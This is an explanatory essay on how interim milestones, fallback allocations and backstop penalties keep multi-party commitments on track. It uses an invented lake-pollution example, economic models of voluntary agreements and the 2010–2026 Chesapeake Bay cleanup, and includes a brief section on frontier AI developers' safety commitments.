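# Interim Milestones and Backstop Penalties in Multi-Party Agreements, and Their Use for AI Safety Commitments

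## What milestones, fallback allocations and backstop penalties do

Companies, states and public agencies often promise together to reach a goal years away, such as a cleaner river or lower emissions from cars. Negotiators have a few standard devices for keeping such promises on course. A *milestone*, or interim target, is a dated target that the parties set on the way to the final goal. A *fallback allocation* is the division of the burden that applies if the parties fail to agree on one or fail to deliver. A *backstop penalty* is a loss that falls on one party, or on all of them, when they miss a target. The word *backstop* alone covers both the fallback allocation and the penalty, where the difference doesn't matter. These devices are of little use unless somebody has both the power and the will to make a party that misses a target lose something.

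An invented case shows what each device is for. Four firms discharge 100 units of phosphorus a year into the same lake: 40 from A, 30 from B, 20 from C and 10 from D. The phosphorus feeds algae that are killing the fish. The firms promise the town that they will cut the yearly total by 40 units within eight years, and so far their agreement contains only that target and deadline.

### Milestones and delay

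Each firm gains by waiting, because it can put off paying for filters, and a filter bought in year seven counts as much toward the final target as one bought in year one. By year six, discharges have hardly fallen. All four firms now need filters at once, and the suppliers can't install that many in the two years left. The target is already out of reach, but no firm has broken its promise, because the deadline hasn't passed.

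So the town asks for a milestone every two years: 10 units, then 20, then 30, then the full 40. If the firms have cut only 3 units by the end of year two, everyone knows with six years left. The cleanup of the Chesapeake Bay, a large estuary on the US east coast, uses two-year milestones for the same reason. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees the cleanup, reports in *Chesapeake Bay Milestones* that the partners used to set one overall goal a decade or more ahead, found such goals difficult to meet, and turned to short-term ones as check-in points.

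The lake's milestones lie on a straight line. Chesapeake Bay Program's draft *Recommendation to the CBP Management Board* (2019) proposed the same approach for the Bay, with a check every two years against a straight path to the final target. A straight line suits a harm that shrinks through many small measures. But a firm whose whole cut will come from one treatment plant that takes five years to build will miss the first two milestones even if it does everything right. The firms could ask for a schedule of 2, 5, 10 and 40 instead, but then the town would struggle to tell whether a firm was building or stalling.

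If discharges were already falling by 5 units a year before the agreement, the four firms will meet every milestone by carrying on as they were. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a survey for the OECD, reports this criticism of a German industry pledge on greenhouse gases. The pledge implied that energy efficiency would improve by an average of 1.2 per cent a year, but it had already improved by 1.8 per cent a year from 1970 to 1993.

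### Fallback allocations and the fight over shares

The four firms have not agreed on how to divide the cuts, and none of them is buying filters while they argue. A proposes equal shares of 10 units each, which would take a quarter of A's discharge and all of D's. D wants every firm to cut by the same percentage, which comes to 16 units for A, 12 for B, 8 for C and 4 for D. B bought some filters last year and wants credit for them. C thinks the cuts should be made wherever they are cheapest, which is at A. All of these principles are reasonable, but each firm has picked the one that suits it.

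A fallback allocation settles how the cuts are divided if the firms cannot agree. Suppose the agreement says that if the firms have not agreed on a division by the end of year one, each must cut its discharge by 40 per cent. This clause also changes the bargaining before the deadline, because no firm will sign a division that is worse for it than the fallback. D is content with the 4 units it would have to cut under the fallback, so it can wait out the year. If the fallback were equal shares, D would be desperate for a deal and A could wait. The choice of fallback therefore largely determines the final division. The firms can still improve on the fallback by trading. If A can remove phosphorus more cheaply than B, for example, B can pay A to take on some of its 12 units.

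The clause can also cover failure to deliver. If C owes 8 units and delivers only 5, either C must make up the other 3 in the next period or the rest of the group must. Unless the firms settle this beforehand, they will argue over shares again the first time one of them falls short.

Researchers disagree about how well industries divide a burden when nobody imposes a formula. In *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a set of research briefs for policy-makers, Barth, Brau and colleagues say an advantage of industry-wide agreements is that firms can share out the work among themselves in the most efficient way. Börkey and Lévêque write that firms seem to adopt equal burdens and ignore differences in cost, though their one example is an agreement with the Dutch chemical industry whose terms they call unusually restrictive. If they are right, equal shares work as a kind of unwritten fallback.

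### Penalties and the body that applies them

At the end of year two, the 40 per cent rule applies because the firms failed to agree. A, C and D have made their first cuts, but B has made none. Total cuts are 7 units instead of 10, and everyone can see that the missing 3 are B's. The local newspaper prints the figures and B expresses regret, but B is now better off than the other three, who have paid for filters.

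A backstop penalty is meant to remove that advantage. Suppose the town charges any firm that misses its milestone for each unit it falls short, and the charge is higher than the cost of removing that unit. B now has a reason to act, provided it expects the town to collect.

The *enforcing body*, here the town council, decides whether a party has missed a target and applies the backstop. A threat is *credible* if the enforcing body would have both the power and a reason to carry it out once a target is missed. The council might have no legal right to levy the charge, or it might be unwilling to levy it because B employs a third of the town and talks of moving away. B can foresee this in year one, and then the penalty would not affect what it does, however large the penalty is.

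Some penalties depend less than others on the enforcer's willingness to act. An *automatic* penalty follows from a rule that the parties or the legislature fixed in advance, once somebody has established that a milestone was missed. With a *discretionary* penalty, the enforcing body still has to decide whether and how to act. A Danish scheme that Börkey and Lévêque describe comes close to being automatic. Energy-intensive firms could get a reduced carbon dioxide tax if they paid for an independent energy audit and then made the investments that the audit showed would pay for themselves within a few years. A firm that failed in its commitments became liable for the full tax and had to repay what it had saved so far. Parliament didn't need to pass anything new, because the tax already existed. The Chesapeake arrangement is discretionary. Chesapeake Bay Program (2024) lists EPA's commitment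 to take "appropriate federal actions" against states that don't fulfil their milestones, which leaves EPA a lot of discretion.

A fixed charge penalizes a firm whose new filter burned down as heavily as one that never ordered a filter, while a council with discretion can treat the two differently. But discretion also gives every firm that misses its target a reason to claim an accident. No penalty is entirely automatic, because someone has to take the measurements and the legislature that wrote the rule can postpone it shortly before it takes effect.

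### What the target measures, and who answers for it

A party meets a *procedural milestone* by taking a specified action, such as hiring an auditor or publishing a plan, and an *outcome milestone* by achieving a measured result, such as removing a set number of tonnes of pollution. The Chesapeake terms are "programmatic" and "numeric" (Southern Maryland Chronicle, *Two Year Milestones Mapping the Way to Clean Water*, 2020). In the lake example, "sign a contract for filters by the end of year one" is a procedural milestone, and "discharge no more than 90 units in year two" is an outcome milestone.

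Procedural milestones are easy to check and within the firm's control, but a firm can meet all of them while the lake gets no cleaner. Börkey and Lévêque point to a similar problem in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own environmental programme. In Canada, assessors check whether plants carry out the codes of practice but don't monitor actual emissions. Outcome milestones measure the result people care about, but factors outside the firms' control also affect it. If the town takes its readings in the lake, a wet spring that washes phosphorus off the farmland will raise them however well the filters work, and the firms will ask for an exemption. A sensible schedule probably uses both, with procedural milestones in the early years, when there is nothing yet to measure. That would also help the firm with the five-year treatment plant, which could meet its early milestones by showing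 a signed contract and a building site.

The 40 units are a *collective target*, which the group must meet as a whole and no single member is answerable for missing. Once the firms have shares of 16, 12, 8 and 4, each has an individual target too. Who bears the penalty is a separate choice, and European governments have paired collective targets with both collective and individual penalties. In most of the agreements that Börkey and Lévêque surveyed, both the target and the liability were collective. The text contained no explicit sanction, but if the industry failed, the government would legislate for every firm, including those that had done their part. Dutch agreements also had collective targets, but the authorities monitored each firm separately and could tighten the operating licence of one whose environmental plans they kept rejecting.

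A penalty on everyone invites *free riding*. B can hope that A, C and D will cut enough to avoid the penalty, and if they don't, B is no worse off than they are. The others have a strong reason to press B to cut, but few ways to do it. Börkey and Lévêque mention peer pressure and expulsion from the trade association, and consider both rather weak. They also describe a Danish framework that left enforcement to the associations. It had produced only one agreement, on car batteries, apparently because associations exist to serve their members and don't like punishing them.

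Collective penalties can still work, at least in theory. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models an industry of identical firms that must all pay a tax if they miss a joint target. Some firms make cuts and others make none, but the group still meets the target. This costs more than necessary, because a few firms make deep, expensive cuts while cheap ones elsewhere go unused. Börkey and Lévêque found little evidence from practice, and what they found didn't support their own worry about free riding. German industry had exceeded its target for phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but this was an easy test because substitutes were on sale at the same price.

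### Between a pledge and a law

The same 40 units could appear in documents with very different force. The weakest is the voluntary pledge, in which firms choose both the target and how to check it. Börkey and Lévêque found that typical pledges of this sort set qualitative aims and generally made no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. The four firms' bare promise was already better than a typical pledge because it included a number and a date.

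In a *negotiated agreement*, industry and public authorities work out the contents together. The authority usually undertakes not to introduce new legislation unless the industry misses its target. The prospect that law will replace a voluntary agreement if it fails is called the *legislative threat*. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model in which this threat leads firms to negotiate. The agreements depend heavily on the threat because most are not legally binding. In six of the seven EU countries for which Börkey and Lévêque give figures, between 58 and 100 per cent of agreements were non-binding. In the seventh, the Netherlands, 90 per cent were binding.

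The legislative threat is a flawed backstop because it is discretionary, it falls on all firms alike, and the politicians who made it may be out of office by the time it matters. It can still work if firms believe it. Barth and colleagues call it crucial for getting ambitious targets, and Börkey and Lévêque suspect that it explains why the Dutch chemical industry accepted demanding targets while German industry agreed only to modest ones. The Dutch firms had good reason to expect regulation to impose the same targets if they refused to negotiate.

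Binding law with staged duties is at the strict end. The legislature fixes the milestones and their dates, each firm owes its own part, and a regulator can take a firm that falls short to court. For the lake, this might mean discharge permits with limits that tighten every two years. The Dutch agreements came fairly close to this. According to Börkey and Lévêque, parliament helped set the targets, industry negotiated only the means and the timetable, and the authorities eventually wrote the targets for 1995, 2000 and 2010 into the licences of individual plants. Governments may avoid going straight to law because they often don't know what is technically possible or what it would cost, and because court proceedings are slow and expensive, as Barth and colleagues point out. But OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, which draws on a number of case studies, finds that the environmental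 effectiveness of softer instruments is often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low.

### Why AI developers' commitments raise the same questions

*Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in much the same position as the four firms. Safeguards take money and time, a developer that adopts them may lose ground to one that doesn't, and a serious accident could harm people who are customers of neither. Several developers have published a *safety framework*, a document stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Where the developer can rewrite the document itself, this is a voluntary pledge in the sense above. Six companies have also accepted deadlines under a White House accord, including, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a deadline of 31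 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. That is a procedural milestone. An outcome milestone would be much harder to write than it was for the lake, because the danger a model poses, unlike phosphorus, has no agreed unit of measurement. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, quoting the news site Semafor. If one of the six has no auditor by the end of December, somebody will have to decide that it missed the deadline and then find a way to penalize it, and the accord by itself gives nobody the legal power to do so.

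## When keeping to the schedule pays

### The compliance condition

In the lake example, firm B made none of its first cuts and came out ahead of the three firms that had paid for filters. Any party can make B's calculation before a deadline. It meets the milestone if

c ≤ p·q·F + V

where c is the cost of meeting the milestone, p the chance that somebody detects a miss, q the chance that the enforcing body then applies the backstop, and F the loss that the backstop brings. V is the value of continued cooperation, meaning whatever the party would forfeit if the others stopped dealing with it after a miss.

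Suppose meeting the milestone costs B 10, the town detects a miss nine times in ten, the charge is 40, and B puts no value on future cooperation. If B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the council will levy the charge, its expected loss from a miss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2. This is less than 10, so B does better to default, even though the charge is four times the cost of meeting the milestone. B complies only if q, its estimate of the chance that the council will levy the charge, is above about 0.28.

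Even if the town caught every miss, B's expected loss would rise only to 8, which is too little to make B comply. Raising the charge to 56 would be enough if q stayed at 0.2, but a heavier charge is harder to impose. If the council would levy a charge of 40 three times in ten but a charge of 100 only once in ten, the larger charge cuts the expected loss from 10.8 to 9, and B stops complying. With the charge at 40 and q at 0.2, B also complies if future cooperation is worth at least 2.8 to it.

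The cost c depends on whether B expects the scheme to last. If B will have to buy the filters eventually, missing a milestone saves only the interest on the money, but if the town drops the target in the meantime, B saves the full price. A party that expects the scheme to collapse therefore has a much higher c than one that expects it to last, even when both face the same bill for filters.

Penalties also tend to arrive late. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a polluter whose agreement isn't legally binding, so the regulator can punish a breach only by asking for a law afterwards. The polluter complies if the promised cuts cost no more than the law would, with the law's cost discounted because it comes later. Suppose B treats a loss one year away as 90 per cent of a loss today, and the charge arrives three years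 after the miss. B then treats a charge of 40 as a loss of only about 29 today, and q has to exceed 0.38 instead of 0.28. Delay also gives a polluter that never meant to comply a reason to sign, because joining the agreement can postpone the law. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that any of them will comply.

### How much a legislative threat can extract

If the only backstop is a legislative threat, q is the chance that the law will pass. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models how a regulator and a polluter negotiate pollution cuts under such a threat.

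For example, suppose that cutting a units costs a firm a², so each further unit costs more than the last. The law would require 10 units, at a cost of 100. If the firm refuses to negotiate and the law passes with probability q, its expected cost is 100q, so it will volunteer any cut for which a² ≤ 100q. At q = 0.5 that means at most 7.1 units, and at q = 0.2 at most 4.5. Both are larger than the average cut if the matter were left to the legislature, which would be 5 and 2 units respectively. The firm will accept a larger cut in exchange for certainty because the last few units under the law would be so expensive.

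These figures are upper limits, and the regulator may get much less. Suppose each unit is worth 20 to the public, so that the net benefit of cutting a units is 20a − a², which peaks at 100 when the firm cuts 10 units. An even chance of a law requiring that cut is worth 50, and the regulator does better with any agreement above 2.9 units. Depending on who bargains better, the two sides could settle anywhere between 2.9 and 7.1 units. Both can therefore prefer an agreement that delivers less than a third of the cut the law would have required.

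Segerson and Miceli find that a high enough probability of legislation makes the socially best level of abatement possible but not guaranteed. In the example, the firm would volunteer the full 10 units only if the law were certain to pass. But a voluntary agreement may let the firm choose cheaper methods. If this cut its costs by a fifth, the firm would be willing to abate 10 units once the law had an 80 per cent chance of passing.

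A firm can also lobby to weaken the law. In Glachant's model, the legislator weighs public welfare against campaign contributions from the polluter. With the numbers above and equal weight on both, the firm contributes 25 to get the requirement cut from 10 units to 5, and complying costs it another 25, so the weakened law still costs it 50 in total. To avoid that cost, a firm that discounts the future by only a tenth would keep to an agreement of up to 6.7 units, more than the weakened law would require. A very impatient firm, for which a future loss of 50 counts as only 20 today, would keep to no more than 4.5. Glachant concludes that regulators should use voluntary agreements very selectively, taking into account the industry and how much lobbying influences the legislature.

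### Free-riding on a collective target

With a collective target, one party's default may not affect whether the penalty is imposed. Dawson and Segerson give an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100, and cutting x units costs it x² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16 and will otherwise tax both firms $4 per unit emitted, which would leave each with $64. A firm that joins the agreement promises to make whatever cuts the target still requires, and shares those cuts with the other firm if it joins too. The table lists firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

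| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 joins** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both join, either can gain $4 by leaving, because the other would rather make all the cuts and earn $84 than face the tax and earn $64. So one firm makes all the cuts, and the industry meets the target at a cost of $16, when an equal split would have cost $8.

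A stricter target makes doing nothing a stable outcome too. If the regulator wants emissions down to 12, a firm acting alone would have to cut 8 units and would be left with $36, the same as under the tax needed to reach that target, so neither firm has a reason to go first. Dawson and Segerson suggest that firms might avoid that outcome, since no firm does worse when the group meets the target and some do better. That seems optimistic, because the firms would first have to agree on which of them makes the cuts.

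In a larger industry, the number of firms that join is the smallest number for which joining is still cheaper than the tax. Suppose four such firms must cut a total of 12 units, and the tax would cost each of them $51. Two firms could cut 6 units each for $36 apiece, but one firm couldn't cut 12 because it only emits 10. So two firms cut and two do nothing. Neither of the two that cut has an incentive to stop, because the agreement would collapse and the tax would take effect.

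In the compliance condition, q is close to 1 for a firm whose exit would certainly make the agreement fail, and close to 0 for a firm whose exit would hardly affect it. The result depends on every firm knowing which kind it is. That's plausible with two or four firms, but with several hundred and a rough estimate of total emissions, hardly any firm could be sure that its own cuts made the difference, and the incentive to make them would mostly disappear.

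Segerson and Wu (2006) consider a harder case in *Nonpoint pollution control*. Farmers pollute the same water, and the regulator can't tell whose pollution is whose without a costly investigation. The regulator gives the farmers a year to meet a target for the water as a whole. If they miss it, every farmer pays a tax based on total pollution, starting the next year and continuing from then on.

Suppose the tax applies only to pollution above the target. A farmer who does nothing in the first year and meets the target every year afterwards saves a year's costs and never pays the tax. The penalty only requires the farmer to start doing what they had already promised, so the first miss goes unpunished. Many real backstops probably have this defect, since replacing a failed voluntary target with a legal duty to meet the same target punishes nobody for the lost years.

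One remedy is to tax pollution from some level below the target, so that farmers who have triggered the tax go on paying even when they meet the target. The tax can be small because it is permanent. If a year's abatement costs a farmer 10 and the discount rate is 5 per cent, a yearly bill of 0.5 is enough to cancel the gain from skipping the first year. But farmers have different costs. If the tax is high enough to make the farmer with the highest costs comply, the others would do extra work to avoid it, which lets somebody else do less. And if no farmer would find it worthwhile to meet the target alone, a year could still pass in which nobody does anything.

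The other remedy is to make the tax retroactive, so that it also covers the first year. Segerson and Wu prove that every farmer then does their efficient share and that no other outcome is stable. Each farmer pays the full tax on the total excess, so a farmer who does one unit less pays the full tax on that unit, whatever the neighbours do. Segerson and Wu note that most taxes can't apply retroactively. An agreement can come close to the same effect by setting out the repayment in advance, as the Danish energy scheme did when it made defaulting firms repay the tax they had saved.

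Segerson and Wu point out two problems with the seemingly simpler solution of fining everybody a large fixed amount whenever the group misses its target. Many different combinations of effort are stable under such a fine, and laboratory attempts to make it work have had poor results.

### Small steps and the last step

Milestones can make a promise easier to keep as well as easier to check. Suppose two neighbouring towns each promise to build 12 units of flood protection. Each unit costs the town that builds it 1 and is worth 2 to the other town, so if both deliver, each gains a net 12. But if all the work is due on the same day, each town can save 12 by not building, and without a penalty neither will build.

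Now suppose the two towns each do one unit a month for a year, and each continues only as long as the other does. A town that skips the first month saves 1 but gives up a net gain of 11 over the remaining months. The value of continued cooperation, V, keeps the arrangement going without an enforcing body.

In the twelfth month, however, there is no cooperation left to lose, so both towns skip that month's step. Both expect this in month eleven, so they have nothing to lose then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Small steps still require a penalty, but a much smaller one. An expected loss of a little over 1 for missing the last step is enough to keep both towns to the whole schedule, whereas a single deadline would need an expected loss of more than 12.

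Economists who study gradual cooperation have looked for ways around the problem of the last step. Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, showed that patient contributors can complete a project over many rounds even if they would not fund it in a single round. It helps if finishing brings a benefit of its own, as with a bridge that is useless until it reaches the other bank, because then whoever makes the final contribution wants to make it. It also helps if nobody knows which round will be the last, because then V never falls to zero. Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two parties that can't undo what they have already done. Their cooperation grows gradually, but when payoffs change smoothly it levels off short of what would be best for both.

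Segerson and Wu's model has the same problem at the last step. If the threat of a tax lapsed once the farmers had met the target, and they could reverse their measures, they would all stop abating the following year. The model therefore assumes that the threat never ends. This matters less for a flood wall, which a town has little reason to knock down once it is built, than for a strip of grass along a stream, which a farmer can plough up in an afternoon.

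Splitting the work into smaller steps can also make a weak penalty sufficient. Firm B defaulted because an expected loss of 7.2 didn't cover a cost of 10. If the town sets two milestones costing 5 each, and missing either brings the full charge, the expected loss exceeds the cost of each step. This fails if the charge is proportional to the shortfall, because missing a step half the size then brings half the charge. Leaving most of the work to the end has the opposite effect. A firm with a treatment plant under construction may have good reason to want cumulative milestones of 2, 5, 10 and 40 units, but this schedule puts three-quarters of the cuts in the final period, when the firm has the least future cooperation to lose.

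### The fallback in bargaining

On the lake, no firm would sign a division that left it worse off than the fallback. Economists call the outcome of failed talks the *disagreement point*. In Glachant's model, each side bargains over the difference between its position with an agreement and without one.

Suppose two cities, East and West, share a reservoir and must together use 10 units less water. Each city loses 1 for every unit it gives up. If they can't agree, the law requires East to give up all 10 units, and each city loses a further 2 in the legal fight. East would then lose 12 and West 2. West will therefore give up at most 2 units in a deal, so the cities can only negotiate over whether East gives up 8, 9 or 10. If the law instead required each city to give up 5 units, both would lose 7 without a deal, and West might agree to give up as many as 7 units.

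Under the first rule, West can rationally refuse nearly everything. Appeals to fairness may shift a unit or two, but a party that the fallback spares has little reason to concede, as the states that share the Colorado River have found. East could still pay West to save some of the water if West can do so more cheaply, but West would then be earning money from a fallback that was meant to make it negotiate.

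Doubt about the fallback can prevent a deal. Suppose East believes a court might overturn the rule and expects to bear only 5 units, while West is confident that it will bear none. Counting legal costs of 2 units each, East will accept at most 7 units in a deal and West at most 2. Together they will accept at most 9 of the 10 units needed, so both would rather go to court, even though at least one of them is wrong about the outcome.

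When several firms bargain with a regulator, a fallback that worries most of them won't achieve much unless it also worries the most reluctant one. In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2003) derive a "toughest firm principle", under which the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

One way to give every party a reason to agree is to make the fallback deliberately unattractive. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such rules *penalty defaults*. They were writing about contract law, where a court fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party wouldn't have chosen, giving that party a reason to settle the matter openly beforehand. If the reservoir rule made each city save 10 units whenever they failed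 to agree, both would lose 12, and each would be better off with a deal even if it had to do all the work.

A penalty default can also encourage parties to disclose information. Under a rule that Ayres and Gertner discuss, a carrier that delivers late doesn't owe damages for unusual losses unless the customer warned it about them, which gives the customer a reason to disclose them beforehand. Bradley Karkkainen applied the idea to environmental regulation in 2006. In the lake example, the town could assume the worst plausible discharge for any firm that supplied no measurements, which would give firms with low discharges a reason to report them promptly.

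However, the reservoir rule would make the cities save twice as much water as anyone needs. Residents of both cities would object, and the officials who had to enforce the rule might too. A default harsh enough to frighten the parties may also make the enforcing body reluctant to apply it. If the parties suspect this, q falls and the rule loses its effect.

### Why enforcing bodies extend deadlines

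When a party misses a target, the enforcing body weighs its own losses and gains. If the council charges B, it may lose jobs and votes, a loss it values at, say, 8. In return, it gets B's cuts sooner and convinces the other firms that it will enforce the next deadline. If those gains are worth only 5 to the council, it will give B another year.

An extension weakens later compliance because it leads the parties to think a charge is less likely, but it is tempting because it does no immediate harm. Suppose B puts the chance of a charge at 0.4 and complies when that chance is at least 0.28. If one extension lowers its estimate to 0.2, B will default on milestones that it would otherwise have met, and the same may be true of firms that have met every deadline so far. An enforcing body has most reason to be strict at the start, when many milestones still depend on its reputation. At the final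 milestone, nothing later in the agreement depends on that reputation, so the enforcing body also has less reason to keep to the schedule.

A party can make leniency more likely by delivering part of what it owes. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, study a regulator that has to work to get a law passed and decides how hard to try. In the legislative example, the law would require the firm to cut 10 units, for a net benefit of 100. Suppose that securing a chance q of passage costs the regulator 100q². If the firm has done nothing, the regulator tries hard enough to reach q = 0.5. If the firm has already cut 2 units, the law would add only 64 to public welfare, and the regulator stops at q = 0.32. The most the firm would concede in an agreement then drops from 7.1 units to 5.9.

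So a small early effort can secure a weaker agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant find that this kind of self-regulation makes society worse off if a voluntary agreement follows it, but better off if the regulator can only legislate. Something similar probably happens at deadlines. If a party has delivered 70 per cent of a milestone, the enforcing body has less to gain by punishing it and a ready excuse not to.

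The enforcing body is more likely to impose a penalty that does it little harm. Segerson and Wu's regulator wants to impose the tax once the farmers have failed, because the tax gets the water clean at the lowest cost and the payments only move money from farmers to the treasury. Closing the farms would hurt the farmers more, but it would also destroy the food and jobs the farms provide. Even with the tax, Segerson and Wu have to assume that investigating the farms is cheap enough to be worthwhile. In a later article, *When Is Reliance on Voluntary Approaches in Agriculture Likely to Be Effective?*, Segerson (2013) concludes that voluntary approaches are likely to work only with sufficient market demand, significant public money, or the political will to regulate if they fail.

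Enforcing bodies can also start with mild sanctions. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes a pyramid of sanctions in which the regulator starts with persuasion and warnings, and moves up to fines and finally the loss of a licence only if the firm keeps failing. If losing its licence would cost B 400, but the council has only a 2 per cent chance of revoking it for one missed milestone, the expected loss is 7.2 and B defaults. If the council would instead levy a fine of 15 four times in five, the expected loss is 10.8 and B complies.

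Escalation also lets the regulator treat a first miss as a possible accident, which matters if many parties miss targets because they are unable to meet them rather than unwilling. Scholars of treaties disagree about whether this is so. But with a milestone every two years and four levels of sanction, a firm that misses every target for the lake doesn't face the highest sanction until year eight, when the agreement ends. A firm that complies until the last milestone and then defaults faces only a warning.

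### Conditions to test against the cases

If this reasoning is right, parties should be more likely to meet burdensome milestones under the following conditions. A case counts against a condition if the parties met such a milestone without it or missed one despite it.

1. The milestone requires more than the parties would have done anyway, so that meeting it costs them something.
2. Somebody other than the party itself can establish that it missed the milestone, and can do so while there is still time to act.
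3. The enforcing body already has the power to apply the backstop and doesn't need a new law or the consent of the party at fault.
4. Applying the backstop costs the enforcing body less than letting the miss pass, or a rule that is hard to change takes the decision out of its hands.
5. The expected loss, reduced for delay and for the chance of an extension, is larger than what the party saves by missing the milestone.
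6. The backstop charges for the time already lost as well as requiring the party to meet the original target from then on.
7. Each party answers for its own share, or can see that its default alone would bring the penalty down on the whole group.
8. The first sanction is mild enough for the enforcing body to use, and heavier ones follow if the party keeps missing targets.
9. Some penalty still applies to the last milestone, and to any party that reverses its measures afterwards.
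10. The fallback allocation leaves every party whose consent is necessary worse off than a reasonable deal would, including the most reluctant one.

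## The Chesapeake Bay cleanup, 2010 to 2026

Rivers from six states and the District of Columbia carry too much nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment into the Chesapeake Bay. The nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae, which use up oxygen as they decay and leave dead zones where fish and shellfish can't survive. In 1987 EPA and some of the states aimed to cut these nutrients by at least 40 per cent by 2000, and in 2000 they aimed to get the Bay off the federal list of impaired waters by 2010. Both agreements were voluntary and both failed, as Mueller (2024) recounts in *40 Years of Chesapeake Bay Restoration*. Mueller writes as a critic, having represented the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, an environmental group, in two lawsuits against EPA. The attempt that began in 2010 added two-year milestones and a threat of federal action to much the same promises, so it is fairly close to a before-and-after test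 of the two additions.

### The pollution limit and its accountability framework

A *total maximum daily load* is the maximum amount of a pollutant that a body of water can receive and still meet its quality standards. EPA issued one for the Bay on 29 December 2010, as it had agreed to do when it settled the first of the Foundation's lawsuits. President Obama's Executive Order 13508 of May 2009 had also directed EPA to build a system for holding the states to account. According to EPA, the Bay's load consists of 276 separate limits, one for each of the three pollutants in each of 92 stretches of tidal water.

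EPA divided the total among the seven jurisdictions, and divided each jurisdiction's share between sources that need a discharge permit under the Clean Water Act and sources that don't. Sewage treatment plants, the largest livestock farms and many city storm drains need a permit, but most farms don't.

Each state then wrote a plan that divided its allowance among treatment plants, farms and towns and explained how each would make its cuts. The states later wrote two more versions, the last in 2019. EPA used a computer model of the watershed to check whether each plan met the state's allowance. It also looked for "reasonable assurance" that the cuts would happen, such as a schedule, clear permit conditions, new sources of money, and a backup in case a risky measure failed.

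The states set milestones every two years. They also had a larger milestone for 2017, when they were to have measures in place for 60 per cent of the pollution cuts, counting from 2009 levels. Measures for all of the cuts were to be in place by 2025. EPA tracked the states' progress each year and published evaluations of their milestones.

A state could trigger federal action by submitting a weak plan or weak milestones, missing a milestone, proposing lax permits, or having no way to get pollution cuts from sources without permits. EPA lists eight actions it may take. It can object to permits a state proposes, require permits for sources that didn't need them before, or require extra cuts elsewhere to offset any new discharge. It can also shift cuts from unpermitted to permitted sources, set allowances for smaller groups of polluters, increase enforcement, redirect grants or attach conditions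 to them, and write water quality standards itself.

The framework didn't specify which action would follow which failure, so a state that fell behind couldn't tell whether it would lose its grants or just get a critical evaluation.

### How the threat changed the 2010 plans

Before the limit took effect, six of the seven draft plans failed to meet all their targets, and none gave full assurance that the cuts would happen, according to EPA's *Watershed Implementation Plan Evaluation and Resultant Allocations* (2010). In September EPA published a draft limit with *backstop allocations* for most of the states. These would impose deeper cuts on treatment plants and other permitted sources where a state's plan fell short.

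The states had about two months to revise their plans, and most improved them. In the final plans, six of the seven met their targets or came very close, and five satisfied EPA in every sector. Delaware tightened the nitrogen limits at three treatment plants. Virginia's governor had objected in June to EPA's use of the Clean Water Act to compel the states, but the state promised more treatment plant upgrades on the James River. It also promised to seek a state law on mandatory farm measures if its farms missed their milestones. EPA withdrew all the backstop allocations it had proposed for Virginia.

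EPA attributes the improvement to cooperation, and its staff did work closely with the states that autumn. It also made concessions, raising New York's allowance by a million pounds of nitrogen and 100,000 pounds of phosphorus after the state complained of unfairness, and letting several states trade one nutrient against the other. Pennsylvania and Virginia were still about 2 per cent over their nitrogen and phosphorus allowances, and closed the gap by agreeing to further cuts from farms and other unpermitted sources. Even so, the threat very likely had some effect, since the states knew exactly what EPA would write into the limit if they didn't improve.

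EPA kept three backstops in the final limit. One applied to New York, whose plan still exceeded its nitrogen allowance by 5 per cent and its phosphorus allowance by 2 per cent. EPA made up the difference by cutting the allowance for the state's treatment plants. New York had calculated the plants' discharges at full capacity. EPA assumed the same standard of treatment but used current flow, which gave a lower total and presumably left the plants less room to grow. That total applied to the plants as a group, and the state was to set individual shares later.

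The other two backstops were milder. Pennsylvania had promised to cut urban stormwater pollution by almost 40 per cent but had no clear strategy for doing it, so EPA moved half of the stormwater pollution that didn't need a permit into the permitted category. In West Virginia it did the same with 75 per cent of the pollution from livestock operations outside the permit system. Neither change required anyone to get a permit, but EPA described them as a signal that it might require permits later if the states didn't make progress.

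In 2010, the threat was credible partly because it was easy to carry out. EPA was already writing the limit and only had to change a number in it. Its demand was also fairly cheap for the states to meet, because improving a plan costs much less than cleaning up a river. When EPA issued the final limit, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, welcomed it but warned that the hardest work, carrying out the plans, was still to come.

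Farm and developer groups challenged the limit in court within days. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Municipal wastewater organizations had joined the case on EPA's side because they expected their own plants to face stricter rules without the limit, which also required cuts from farms.

### Pennsylvania falls behind

Pennsylvania has no shoreline on the Bay, but the Susquehanna River carries pollution from the state's farms and towns into the Bay. The 2010 limit gave Pennsylvania about 40 per cent of the nitrogen allowance for all seven jurisdictions, so the cleanup could hardly succeed without the state.

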